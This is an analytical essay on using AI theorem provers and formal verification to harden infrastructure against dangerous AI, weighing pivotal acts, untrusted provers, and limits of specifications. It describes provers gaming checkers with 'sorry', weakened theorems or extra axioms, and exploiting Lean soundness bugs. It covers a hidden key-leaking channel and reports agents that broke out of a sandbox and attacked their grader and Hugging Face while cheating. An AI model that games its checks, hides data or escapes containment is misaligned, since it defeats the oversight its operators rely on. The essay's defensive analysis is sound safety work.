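Yudkowsky's claim still holds where a system's effects matter more than its code. One of lc's critics gives the example of a design for nanotechnology that burns GPUs. Even if people could understand the design in principle, they might need months or years to establish that it would attack only GPUs and not humans. A proof about the design's software wouldn't establish this without a trustworthy description of the physical world. People can prove that a compression library works without answering such a question, but the library wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

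The red-car argument is harder to settle. lc thinks it "just turned out to be wrong", because models improve fastest at whatever companies train them to do. Habryka, another LessWrong user, replies that Yudkowsky never denied that people could build an AI that was good only at chess. Habryka takes the argument to be that an AI able to do enough useful work to help save the world will also be good at dangerous things. Whether theorem proving is more like chess or general research is an empirical question, discussed in a later section.

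#### The other company's computers

The strongest part of Yudkowsky's argument, when applied to infrastructure, is the first premise. A company that wants to build a dangerous AI doesn't have to break into anything, because it owns or rents its computers and can train the AI on machines that run perfectly verified software. Securing water plants and power grids would make it harder for the finished AI to do some kinds of damage, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building the AI.

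Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for GPUs that run only programs with valid proofs comes closer. If every advanced chip worked this way, and people agreed on a good safety specification, a careless company couldn't run its AI, which might count as a pivotal act. But chipmakers would have to build the hardware, governments would have to require it, and somebody would have to deal with the ordinary GPUs that people already own. Yudkowsky could fairly say that a theorem prover does only the easy part of this plan, because the rest requires power over people who don't want to cooperate.

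Several of his premises therefore don't apply to hardening, because it is less ambitious than a pivotal act. It needs no superhuman insight, developers can train a prover safely, and a checker can confirm much of the result. Bob would call it adding "one more thingy to a big pool". That is a serious criticism only if nothing less than a pivotal act is worth doing.

### Must a single act save the world?

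Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agrees with Yudkowsky that there are no weak pivotal acts but, unlike him, concludes that no single institution should attempt any pivotal act. He cares about the pivotal outcome, a change large enough to put humanity on a safer path. Many companies and states could bring one about by each doing a part, which he calls a pivotal process.

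In Critch's example, the whole internet is hardened until it is "way more secure", and a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if different countries and companies designed, built and installed the parts. Critch thinks the process would be safer because it wouldn't change the whole world at once. It would also be less frightening. A laboratory that planned to burn everyone else's GPUs would give its rivals a reason to rush, and it would have to recruit people willing to violate other countries' borders. He admits that coordination would be very difficult, and he asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the outcome would be enough to protect the world.

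Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is the most direct of his easily found remarks on hardening. He asks Critch what "way more secure" means, and whether it means that AGIs with superhuman security skills have rewritten every system to be formally unhackable, even by attacks such as Rowhammer. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one part of a computer's memory so rapidly that bits flip in a neighbouring part, which should be impossible under the chip's logical design. Yudkowsky also asks who would control the pulse emitters, and what would happen to countries that refused to have their computers monitored. He says he chose "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

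An engineer who answered him thought the security half of the plan was less exotic than he implied. Rowhammer requires the attacker to run code on the target machine, usually for minutes or longer, and to know exactly which hardware and software it uses. Engineers can already build systems that nobody can realistically hack remotely, by putting the code in read-only memory, accepting only a few fixed kinds of message, and having three separate computers vote on every result. This doesn't require superhuman AI, but the systems must be simple and have few inputs, so the approach suits a pump controller much better than a laptop.

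It doesn't describe the other half of Critch's plan, a system that looks for rogue AI. That system has to read whatever traffic the AI sends, and its owners would have to keep updating it as AI changed. Each update is another opportunity for an attacker. The engineer worked out a design that would limit the damage from a hacked monitor, but conceded that a rogue AI might not look suspicious enough to set off an alarm. The system would then fail without being hacked. A proof that the monitor's software follows its detection rules wouldn't help if the rules were wrong.

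Another commenter objects that "safer" can mean either less likely to cause harm directly or likely to result in less harm overall. When US regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they made it less likely that a bad test would harm someone, but the lack of testing then did much more harm. Similarly, a narrow prover could be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but one might happen anyway because its makers had spent their time on something too small to prevent it. This is probably the best short explanation of why Yudkowsky's supporters don't find the safety of weak AI reassuring.

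#### Using up the free energy

Christiano rejects the idea of a pivotal act more thoroughly than Critch does. He thinks aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues what its users intend, can reduce the danger in many ways, none of which has to be decisive. It can speed up alignment research, demonstrate the risks convincingly, and consume the "free energy" that a hostile AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

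Unpatched vulnerabilities are a good example of free energy, though Christiano's list doesn't mention verified software. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security benchmark, using at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An AI trying to get money, computing power or copies of itself on other people's machines could use such flaws too. If defenders have already removed most of them, the AI has to try something harder, and people have more time to notice.

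Some invented numbers illustrate what is at stake in this disagreement. Suppose there are five dangerous years, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe, for a total risk of about 41%. If hardening and other modest measures reduce the yearly chance to 7%, the total falls to about 30%, a large improvement even though no single measure was pivotal. But if the danger lasts until somebody stops every careless developer, a 7% yearly chance adds up to more than 90% after 32 years, and hardening has mainly delayed catastrophe. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic still, since he expects the yearly risk to rise quickly towards certainty as more groups learn how to build AGI.

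So the argument depends on whether something else will end the dangerous period. Christiano hopes that alignment research will, with AI doing more and more of the work. He thinks AI will become very useful for that research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. But he agrees that if extremely powerful hostile AI were already running on a server farm somewhere, humanity would have very little chance of keeping control, however much of its infrastructure had been verified.

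His hope also depends on how long AI stays both useful and manageable. A comment under *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* says it may be hard to stop at a system that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more capable than people. Plans to build defences with such systems need them to stay at that level until the defences are finished. This is a serious problem for hardening, because a water company may take years to install a verified controller that a prover can produce in an afternoon.

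#### The turn towards a global stop

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restated their case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, in which an AI company disputes their views, calls the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. MIRI now campaigns for governments to stop the development of more powerful AI.

One of the argument's premises seems to have softened. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that people couldn't simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs were everywhere and algorithms kept improving. lc cites the new book as evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer think so, and argues that governments could prevent the development of AGI for more than two years if they were serious. One of lc's critics replies that Yudkowsky always allowed for delay and only denied that it could last forever. On either reading,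 a treaty that held for even ten years would give people time for slow work such as replacing old software. The treaty would do what the pivotal act was supposed to do, so people could justify using a theorem prover on a power grid without claiming that it could save the world.

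## The case for using a powerful AI that nobody trusts, and checking its proofs

Yudkowsky's argument seems to leave two choices, an AI too weak to protect anything or one too strong to trust. Some people who want to verify the world's software would choose the strong one anyway. They would have the most capable AI available write code and proofs, assume it might be hostile, and use nothing it wrote until a checker had accepted the proof.

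Such an AI is narrow only in its output. It may know how to attack a power grid, as long as checked proofs are all it can send out. Developers don't have to remove any of its abilities, and some already build provers this way. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover built at Amazon Web Services around Fable 5, a general model from Anthropic. Without further training, the model solved nearly every problem in several standard benchmarks. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make formal verification mainstream, although few industrial engineers use it today, even for aircraft and medical devices. If he is right, general models may well write most of the proofs, whether or not anyone builds a specialized prover.

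### Why the prover's motives don't affect the proof

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, divide a proof-finding system into a proposer, which guesses proofs, and a verifier, which checks each guess. The proposer controls only the order in which the verifier receives candidates, so any candidate that passes is a proof, even if the proposer was trying to deceive people.

People learn much less from a prover's failure than from a proof. Kang and Kim prove that any program that stops after a limited number of guesses will fail on infinitely many provable statements, however good its guesses are. When a prover returns no proof, people can't tell whether none exists or the prover is hiding one.

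The AWS prover may answer with a proof or a refutation, and either has to pass the checker. If the checker works, a hostile prover can't get a false claim accepted or a true one refuted. It can only withhold answers. A water company that got no answer would keep its old software for longer, which is bad but easy to notice.

### What an accepted proof guarantees

Suppose a controller stores readings in 100 memory cells, numbered 0 to 99, and must never write outside them. A test covers only one run, but a proof can cover every run by using an invariant, a property that stays true throughout. Here the invariant might be that the cell number is between 0 and 99. The proof shows that this is true when the program starts, that no step can make it false, and that while it is true the program can't write outside the cells. By induction on the number of steps, no run of any length breaks the rule.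 Those three facts are true regardless of why the AI chose that invariant.

As Kang and Kim point out, this makes the real controller safe only if the checker rejects every invalid proof, the axioms are consistent, the definitions express what people mean by "safe", and the mathematical model matches the installed machine.

The second condition is weaker than it may seem, because the axioms don't have to be true in every respect. Suppose the axioms prove that no input breaks the program, but some input does. Anyone could run the program on that input, and a record of the run would amount to a proof that the claim is false. The axioms would then prove both the claim and its negation. So if the axioms are consistent, the claim is true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system strong enough for this work can't prove its own consistency, so people have to assume it. But mathematicians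 already make the same kind of assumption for all their theorems, and an attacker could find easier weaknesses to exploit than an inconsistency in the axioms.

Only the third condition fails for the absolute-value program that always returns 0. A hostile author can exploit the same weakness less visibly. Suppose a specification requires a database to return the right ten records but doesn't say in what order. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, so each answer can carry about 21.8 bits of hidden information. If the program also handles a 256-bit secret key, twelve answers can leak all of it to someone who knows the encoding. Every answer would be correct and the proof would be valid. Requiring the records in one specified order closes this channel.

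Even then, the program could leak the key through its timing or power use, much as the login program could leak a password. Engineers can write specifications about timing, but they need a hardware model that includes timing.

*Algebraic World Model* (2026) tested which errors a Lean-based procedure catches by planting errors in proofs about a game. The procedure rejected all 12 invalid proofs, and a separate audit flagged all six theorems that were true only because their conditions could never be met. But the procedure missed every error planted in the model's rules, and it missed theorems that referred to the wrong goal. These are small numbers from one game, but the four conditions would lead us to expect this pattern.

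The fourth condition also covers translation. The AWS team wrote programs in Rust and used a tool to translate them into Lean, so its proofs are about the translations. To check that the two versions agreed, the team ran both on the same inputs. Of 2,356 problems, 2,045 produced a program that passed every stage. This is useful evidence, but testing can miss an input on which the two versions differ.

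People can also disagree about where the verified part of a product ends. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries that CE Labs had partly verified. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code itself. Both statements could be true, but a data leak would harm customers whichever part was at fault.

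Proof is still useful despite these problems. As *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* puts it, we always have to trust something, but verification "radically shrinks how many things we need to trust." But if a hostile AI writes the proof, people have to examine the things they still trust much more carefully, because the AI may be searching them for gaps.

### Stopping a prover from cheating

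An AI that earns a reward whenever the checker accepts its work may learn to satisfy the checker without proving the theorem. Ganguly and colleagues name three ways to do this in Lean. The AI can weaken the theorem, use "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof), or add an axiom that assumes what it was supposed to prove.

Their system freezes the file up to and including the statement of the theorem, so the prover can change only the proof. It also has a list of permitted axioms and rejects any proof that uses others. When the prover reports success, a separate tool called Comparator checks the file again with a copy of Lean that the prover can't modify, and the system accepts the proof only if it passes this check.

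For a new set of test problems, the team also separated specifying from proving. One agent writes each statement before the prover sees it, so the prover can't choose an easier one. The team also asks this agent for some false statements, such as claims with a limit that is off by one. If the prover proves a statement that was supposed to be false, the specification contains a mistake. This is a good check on carelessness, but it is weaker against a hostile model, because if the same model does both jobs, it might write statements with gaps that it can exploit later.

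Earlier evaluations show why these precautions matter. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Chinese prover, to a bug in older versions of Lean. It also warns about a command, which Comparator forbids, that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. Anyone who accepts such a proof has to trust the entire compiler, and people have used known compiler bugs to "prove" false statements.

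Rute (2025) had sketched a similar tool on Lean's discussion forum in May 2025. One party would write the theorem, an untrusted agent would supply the proof, and the tool would confirm that the statement proved was identical to the one written. He advised against relying on Lean's ordinary command for listing a proof's axioms, since it belongs to the user interface and may have bugs. Ganguly and colleagues say that their recheck runs this command, so that part of their defence may be weaker than it looks.

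### The summer of checker bugs

All these defences depend on the checker, and in 2026 people found that Lean's was less reliable than many had assumed. A soundness bug is a flaw in the checker's kernel that lets someone prove a false statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that one such bug is enough to make any statement provable, because every statement follows from a false one.

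In July Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another language. Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in a postmortem quoted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to check one expression, and Kumar's proof put something there that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Someone had reported the nanoda bug about a week before the kernel bug, and Kumar couldn't rule out that the AI had seen the report. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a reduced version of the proof.

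The table lists this bug with four others from the same summer. Lean (2026) credits the first to Patrick Hulin, who had help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the last three to an OpenAI researcher who used the company's internal models. Lean4lean, also in the table, is another checker, and its developers are trying to prove it correct.

| What was wrong | Release with the fix | Would a second check have caught a false proof? |
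|---|---|---|
| A program running alongside the kernel could make it accept any theorem | 4.32.1, 22 July | Yes, Comparator was enough |
| The kernel left part of certain nested data types unchecked | 4.32.2, 28 July | Not Comparator alone, but an up-to-date nanoda would have |
| The result of a comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | 4.34.0, 14 September | Yes, nanoda catches both known exploits |
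| The kernel skipped a safeguard when it couldn't work out what kind of term it had | 4.34.0, 14 September | Not nanoda, which had the same bug, but probably lean4lean |
| A 32-bit counter could overflow and corrupt the checker's memory | 4.34.0, 14 September | Yes, if the second checker didn't use Lean's runtime |

Running several checkers would have helped in every case, though no single checker would have been enough. The checkers also have to be independent of each other. Lean4lean had the July bug too, because its developers had copied that part of the design from the official kernel. Lean's developers fixed the bugs, added further checks to the kernel, and promised to invest in more independent checkers. They also made the July bug a public test, Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which the repaired kernel and most of the other checkers pass by rejecting the bad proof.

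Lean's developers point out that the three September bugs need a deliberately constructed input, so they wouldn't affect someone only checking their own work. That is reassuring for most mathematicians, but much less so for this plan, which assumes that the proof's author may be hostile.

A user can also be fooled even when the kernel has no fault. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as checked because of a bug in a function that cuts up text. The security company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. A proof that an editor displays as checked therefore still needs a separate recheck.

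Once someone fixes a bug in a proof checker, a computer can recheck every stored proof, and those that relied on the bug will fail. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) overlooks this when it concludes, from what the mathematician Terence Tao called the "summer of Lean soundness bugs", that AI will produce so many proofs that most of the flaws will escape notice. The real danger is that an operator may install software whose proof relied on a bug before anyone knows the bug exists.

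#### A bet on the next false proof

Two practitioners who disagree about how serious this is have bet $256, with the money going to charity. Under the terms in their post, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max wins if, within a year, an AI-written proof passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and they need 48 hours or more to discover that it is flawed. Otherwise Thomas wins.

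Max expects companies to train models by rewarding them for accepted proofs, and such training has repeatedly produced models that cheat. Thomas agrees that some AI will cheat and that people will find more bugs in Lean. But he thinks a trick that gets past the kernel will probably look odd when examined another way. For example, the faulty definition in the Collatz proof produces an error before it reaches the kernel if it is written out as ordinary source code. He worries more about a small trick hidden in an enormous proof, since AI models can easily produce 100 million lines of code.

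Thomas's argument is persuasive for famous theorems, because experts will want to study them. A proof about a pump controller will attract far less attention. If nobody studies it, the community's skill at spotting strange proofs won't help, and the operator has only the automatic checks.

Both men also worry that rewarding a model for getting past a checker could teach it to deceive, since the company could end up rewarding it for exploiting bugs nobody has found. A model that learned to fool both Lean and the AI systems monitoring it could probably fool many people as well. Rejecting its bad proofs would protect the software, but the company would still have trained a model that is better at deceiving, and might then use that model for other work.

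### The prover has more than one way out

The main objection to the plan is that a modern prover does much more than send a proof to a checker. The AWS prover can read and write files and run commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep programs isolated. It can also start copies of itself to work on parts of a problem, and the hardest proofs needed more than 300 of these sub-agents in a single run. One computer couldn't run enough copies of Lean to support them, so the team spread that work over a network of machines. Building a Lean file can run arbitrary code, so those machines may be running code that the prover wrote.

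The final proof is a narrow output, but a hostile prover could do harm while searching for it, even if the checker later rejected the proof.

AI agents exceeded their authorised scope during tests in 2026. Kang and Kim report that the attack on Hugging Face in July involved about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment. OpenAI had tested and validated that environment beforehand. Max and Thomas write that the UK's AI Security Institute then reported a similar breach.

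These incidents don't show that a prover would do the same. OpenAI had asked its agents to exploit software and had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, whereas a prover's task gives it much less reason to attack anything. But most of the agents had already completed their task by cheating, and they first attacked the software that graded them, which for a prover is the proof checker. The incidents also show that developers can't assume a sandbox works just because it has passed their tests.

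### What isolation would cost

The natural reply is to cut the prover off from outside networks. A prover working on a fixed theorem needs the theorem, Lean and its mathematical library, and a lot of computing power, none of which requires the internet. Even the AWS team's pool of machines could run on a private network inside a sealed building.

A building with no outside connection, from which people remove a single file at the end, would be easier to secure than an ordinary sandbox. Kang and Kim observe that a sandbox blocks only what passes through its monitor, so instead of proving that a program is safe, one must prove that it has no unmonitored way out. The list of ways out of such a building is short enough to inspect, but nobody may be able to write a complete list for software with limited internet access.

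The file can be fairly safe too. Comparator uses a format that contains the definitions and proofs but no code for the receiving computer to run, which Thomas calls a "narrow, inert channel". The proof could still exploit a bug in the checker, so Thomas would like to run Comparator's untrusted part in a sandbox that people have proved secure. This is slightly circular, because an AI that helped prove the first such sandbox secure would have to work in an unproved one. But people proved seL4 correct without AI, so they could start from something like that.

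Nobody seems to have measured how much isolation would reduce an AI's usefulness. Ganguly and colleagues didn't test their prover with parts of the system removed, or compare it with the same model simply using Lean as a tool. So we don't know how much it gains from its shell or its hundreds of helpers, or how it would perform in a sealed building.

A sealed prover probably loses little skill if it only has to prove theorems, because the theorem is fixed and the library can be copied in advance. Access to the model is a bigger obstacle. Companies usually keep their best models on their own computers and offer them over the internet. A water company that wanted a sealed prover would have to persuade the developer to run one for it, or use a downloadable model, which might be less capable.

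Isolation would interfere much more with the other jobs in hardening. An AI that writes specifications has to learn how the plant works, and one that installs software has to reach the plant's computers. People could do these jobs and give the sealed prover only theorems to prove, but they would then be doing much of the work that AI was supposed to save them.

If the AI also writes the code, people have to take a program out of the building and run it. Unlike the proof file, this program is meant to act on the world. Once it controls a pump, the seal on the building no longer limits what it can do, and the proof limits it only as far as the specification and the model of the plant are correct.

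## The case that the gap between specification and world defeats the plan

Some sceptics think the plan fails at that last condition. They accept that AI can find proofs and that a checker can confirm them, but they doubt that anyone can describe the physical world well enough for a proof to guarantee much about it.

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" disputes Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems". He argues that a proof is about symbols, so it guarantees something about the world only if the symbols describe the world accurately. Biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules, and for many dangers nobody could collect the measurements that such rules would need. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

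### What the Mars proof covered

Dickson's most useful example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. NASA's engineers used a verification tool to search every state that a landing computer's design could reach, so they knew the design had no bugs for any legal input. They had no proof that the descent would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

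This probably understates what verified software is worth against an attack, because the software on Mars had no attacker looking for bugs. Someone attacking a water plant from another continent can't physically damage a transistor, so they have to go through the software or the staff. Fixing the software removes much of what they could try.

Dickson also asks why nobody has such proofs already, given how valuable they would be. Carmakers use formal methods to check a self-driving car's internal picture of the road, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Omohundro replies that AI is about to make proofs much easier to produce. That is a good answer for software, where labour was the main obstacle, but a weaker one for cars, because easier proofs don't help a carmaker predict what a pedestrian will do next.

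### Four levels, and one gap that a proof closes

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to test programs on random inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he separates four levels. Properties, the things that should always or never be true, are at the top, followed by the specification, the implementation and reality.

For a login program, the property might be that no stranger gets in, and the specification might say that the program admits only people who enter the right password. A program that admits a thief with a stolen password meets this specification but violates the property. A proof can show that the implementation meets the specification, but the code runs on a physical computer, whose memory a Rowhammer attack can corrupt.

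So a proof closes only one of the three gaps. People who want to verify infrastructure often agree. One engineer who promotes formal methods for AI security thinks verification is worth the effort, but treats it as one of several layers of defence because it can't help people who were wrong about what the computer should do.

Hatfield-Dodds is harsher about the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, which asks for an explicit world model. He thinks the problem remains unsolved and the proposal's supporters have "just moved it around a bit", because they now have to convince him that the model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time listing threats directly. He supports the research as part of a varied portfolio, but he turned down an offer to co-author the paper.

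Moving the problem from the code to the specification can still make it smaller if the specification is easier to inspect. That gain disappears if the specification refers to a world model that is longer than the code and harder to check.

### A DNA synthesiser that refuses dangerous orders

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan against bioterrorism includes a DNA synthesiser that makes only what has been proven safe. Hatfield-Dodds says this requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Whether he is right depends on what the proof has to show.

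Suppose first that it has a list, L, of forbidden sequences. An order is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four building blocks of DNA. The specification is:

for every order s, if the machine makes s, then no sequence in L occurs anywhere in s.

Every term in this specification is exact. A program can compare each listed sequence with every position in the order, and a prover can show that the program never misses a match. The prover needs no knowledge of biology, just as a word processor can find a word without understanding the document.

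The specification still has a gap. DNA normally has two strands, and each determines the other, because A pairs with T and C pairs with G. A customer could order the partner of a forbidden strand, which has a different sequence of letters, and use it to make the forbidden one. A machine that accepted the order would still satisfy the specification. Adding the partner strands to the list fixes this, but only someone who knows some biology would think to do it.

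A customer could also respell the sequence. Cells read DNA three letters at a time to build proteins, and most of a protein's building blocks have several three-letter spellings. If each of 300 positions in a protein had two spellings, about 2 × 10^90 DNA sequences (2^300) would produce the same protein. No list could hold them all, so the specification should compare the proteins that sequences encode instead of their letters. Biologists know the translation rules well, so this specification is as exact as one that compares letters.

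The real difficulty is a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed. To cover it, the specification would have to be:

for every order s, if the machine makes s, then s is harmless to humans.

Nobody can define "harmless" in terms a prover could use. Dickson points out that a genetic sequence might do harm as the genome of a new virus, or because somebody inserts it into human cells with a gene-editing tool. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do would require simulating it inside a body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. Google scientists needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of one human brain.

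A prover can't solve this problem by searching harder, because axioms that describe only the synthesiser don't determine whether a new sequence kills people. Somebody has to add facts about biology, which come from experiments. A narrow AI doesn't have those facts and can't discover them by proving theorems.

#### An approved list instead of a forbidden one

Omohundro has since explained that he and Tegmark had a simpler plan in mind, in which a biosafety board would decide which sequences are safe and the machine would have to prove only that it makes no others. The critics were responding to a stronger claim in the two men's manifesto, which called for design software whose products were "provably safe for humans". The simpler plan answers their objection because its specification is exact, and the machine would not make new viruses because the board hasn't approved them.

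An approved list also stops every harmless new sequence until the board approves it. In the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds challenged supporters to specify a safe biology laboratory without blocking the research of the biologist Kevin Esvelt. With such a list, the board has to meet that challenge using ordinary scientific judgement.

Customers and inspectors would also need to know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Dickson thinks this would take intensive and continuous physical inspection, because a manufacturer could hide a back door in the circuits. Supporters would use cryptography to tie the proof to a particular machine, but this works only if the hardware holding the keys resists tampering.

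### Models that err on the safe side

Nora Ammann, who now runs ARIA's programme, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She agrees that every guarantee is about a model, and that no model is perfect. But she thinks the model can be vague as long as it isn't wrong. It should be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything the real system can do, and perhaps some things that it can't. If R is the set of real behaviours and M the set that the model allows, then:

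if R ⊆ M and everything in M is safe, everything in R is safe.

A water tank shows how little detail this can require. Suppose the tank overflows above 100 centimetres and the level can rise by at most 2 centimetres a minute. A simple backup controller needs up to 3 minutes to close the inlet, during which the water can rise by 6 centimetres, so it can prevent an overflow if it takes over at 94 centimetres or below. If the software checks the level every minute and hands control to the backup whenever the level is above 92, the tank never overflows, even if the main controller is a hostile AI. The proof needs a few measurements and no simulation of the water, but it fails if the model leaves out a second inlet.

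Ammann describes a general version of this design, in which software only has to verify, over a short time horizon, that the backup could still recover. She also proposes a monitor that compares the system's behaviour with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious mode if they diverge. In a comment on Dickson's essay, Martinez Suñe objects that Dickson wrongly describes supporters as promising zero failures, since they also accept guarantees that only limit the probability of harm.

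A cautious model may make it impossible to prove that a safe system is safe. Omohundro gives an example in the comments on *Provably Safe AI*. If x is any number from 0 to 1, x − x is always 0, but the crudest method treats the two x's separately and concludes only that the answer lies between −1 and 1. That is true, but it would make a safe system look dangerous if anything above 0.5 caused an accident. Better methods track the connection between the two x's, but a complicated system has a vast number of such connections.

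A sceptic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible. That objection is wrong for the water tank, but it may well be right for the human body. The sceptic also says that monitoring would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. This seems unfair, because the monitor is there in case the model is wrong.

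Ammann proposes a cautious model for DNA as well. She would ask only whether a virus could get into a human cell at all. Scientists would model each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch 100 nanometres in radius. With 10 viral proteins and 3,000 human ones, that makes 30,000 small problems instead of a simulation of a body's 36 trillion cells. The machine would block some useful gene therapies, since they have to enter cells too, but she accepts that.

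Someone still has to get the 30,000 small problems right. Herpes simplex uses four proteins together to enter a cell, so a model that tested only whether any one of them could do so alone would approve a dangerous virus. The test also covers only viruses, and a sequence could do harm by enabling a harmless bacterium to make a toxin. Ammann's scheme leaves a much smaller scientific problem to solve than Dickson's, but she concedes that it is too hard for current methods.

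### Known laws and hostile designers

Omohundro thinks Dickson underrates physics. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the known laws account for everything in everyday life, and he adds that one can prove facts about a system without simulating it. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k. Its displacement x and acceleration a obey ma = −kx, from which it follows that the energy

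E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes, where v is the weight's velocity. Since ½mv² can't be negative, x can never be further from zero than √(2E/k), however long the weight bounces.

One critic replied that a brain or a large neural network is unlikely to have such a convenient law. Another observed that a person who knew only the fundamental laws couldn't predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. In practice, engineers rely on simplified models they have tested against experience.

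Those models work well, as Omohundro says, citing the world's five million bridges. Engineers follow design rules, and a formal proof could show that an AI's design follows them too. But the rules are meant for designers who want the bridge to stand. One commenter expected to have no trouble designing a bridge that followed the rules and still collapsed. This is a serious objection to any plan that lets a possibly hostile AI do the designing, since the checker would accept such a design. Omohundro agreed that today's rules probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary. He wants proofs that cover every action available to a specified class of attackers, which would require far more detailed models than bridge builders use now.

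A commenter on Dickson's essay explained why software is easier. Proving that a program resists attack requires knowing what it does on every input, which its code determines. A proof that it never harms anything else would have to take account of everything else, since a series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an undiscovered bug in an old database server on the other side of the world. Hardening mostly needs the first kind of proof, so the sceptics' argument weakens plans for proving that a powerful AI is harmless much more than plans for verifying a water company's firewall.

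### A wager on an unpickable lock

Hatfield-Dodds has bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 on whether proofs can secure a simple physical object, the mechanical lock proposed in *Provably Safe AI*. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless somebody has designed a lock, formally proved that nobody can pick it mechanically, and made at least three copies. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one, and they may study the design beforehand. Goldhaber wins if they make a credible attempt and fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, each man gives half his stake to charity.

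At these odds, Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning is one in eleven, or about 9%. He later put his chance below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months, and none had started. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work. As of July 2026, neither man had announced a settlement.

If nobody attempts the lock, Hatfield-Dodds will collect his money without anyone learning whether it is possible. The discussion of the terms is more informative, because people immediately disagreed about what "pick" means. One asked about a custom device that does something no locksmith would expect, and another about an electronic key with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors.

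Omohundro replied that "any formal security claim will always be relative to a specified class of attackers". He suggested separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that nothing within the attacker's reach reveals the correct pattern. This is a good idea and might defeat the electronic key. But the proof would still need a model of what tools can do to metal, and someone would have to decide which tools to include.

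### Where the missing knowledge would come from

Ammann says her approach suits fields that scientists understand well and where chaotic effects don't dominate, such as power grids and supply chains. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. A commenter on the same post asked how anyone could make a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which would be needed to prove that an AI can't manipulate its operators. Nobody has a good answer, so the proof doesn't cover an attacker who persuades an employee to grant access.

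Her plan for writing the models does keep the AI narrow. She would train systems to be very good at a modelling language. Human experts would write the model and be able to read all of it, and the systems would suggest edits and point out surprising consequences. This should work for the water tank, because the plant's engineers already know how fast it fills. A model of a power grid would need many more facts, but engineers know most of those too.

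The arrangement can't supply facts that the experts don't have. Dickson doubted that even AGI would help much, since human experts have already spent millions of hours on these models. AI has become much better at research since then, so he may be wrong. But an AI that could greatly improve the models wouldn't be narrow in skill. To work out which new sequences are harmless, it would have to understand what makes a virus dangerous, and somebody could use that understanding to design a dangerous virus.

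## Can skill at proving be had without general capability?

People can build a program that plays superhuman chess and does nothing else. If proving theorems is like chess, they could also build a strong but narrow prover, which would need far fewer precautions than a general model. But if proving well takes most of the abilities of a general researcher, a strong prover will have those abilities too. As of late 2026, provers built on general models have most of the best results, but a weaker, specialised prover might still be good enough for the software that people want to verify.

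### Provers that can do nothing else

Some provers in everyday use are as narrow as any chess program. Dafny and Verus, two of the tools in the 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, leave most of the proving to an SMT solver. An SMT solver extends a SAT solver to formulas about things like integers and arrays, and searches using rules that people wrote. It proves a claim by showing that no values make the claim false. The automatic provers in Cuoq's absolute-value example were of this general kind.

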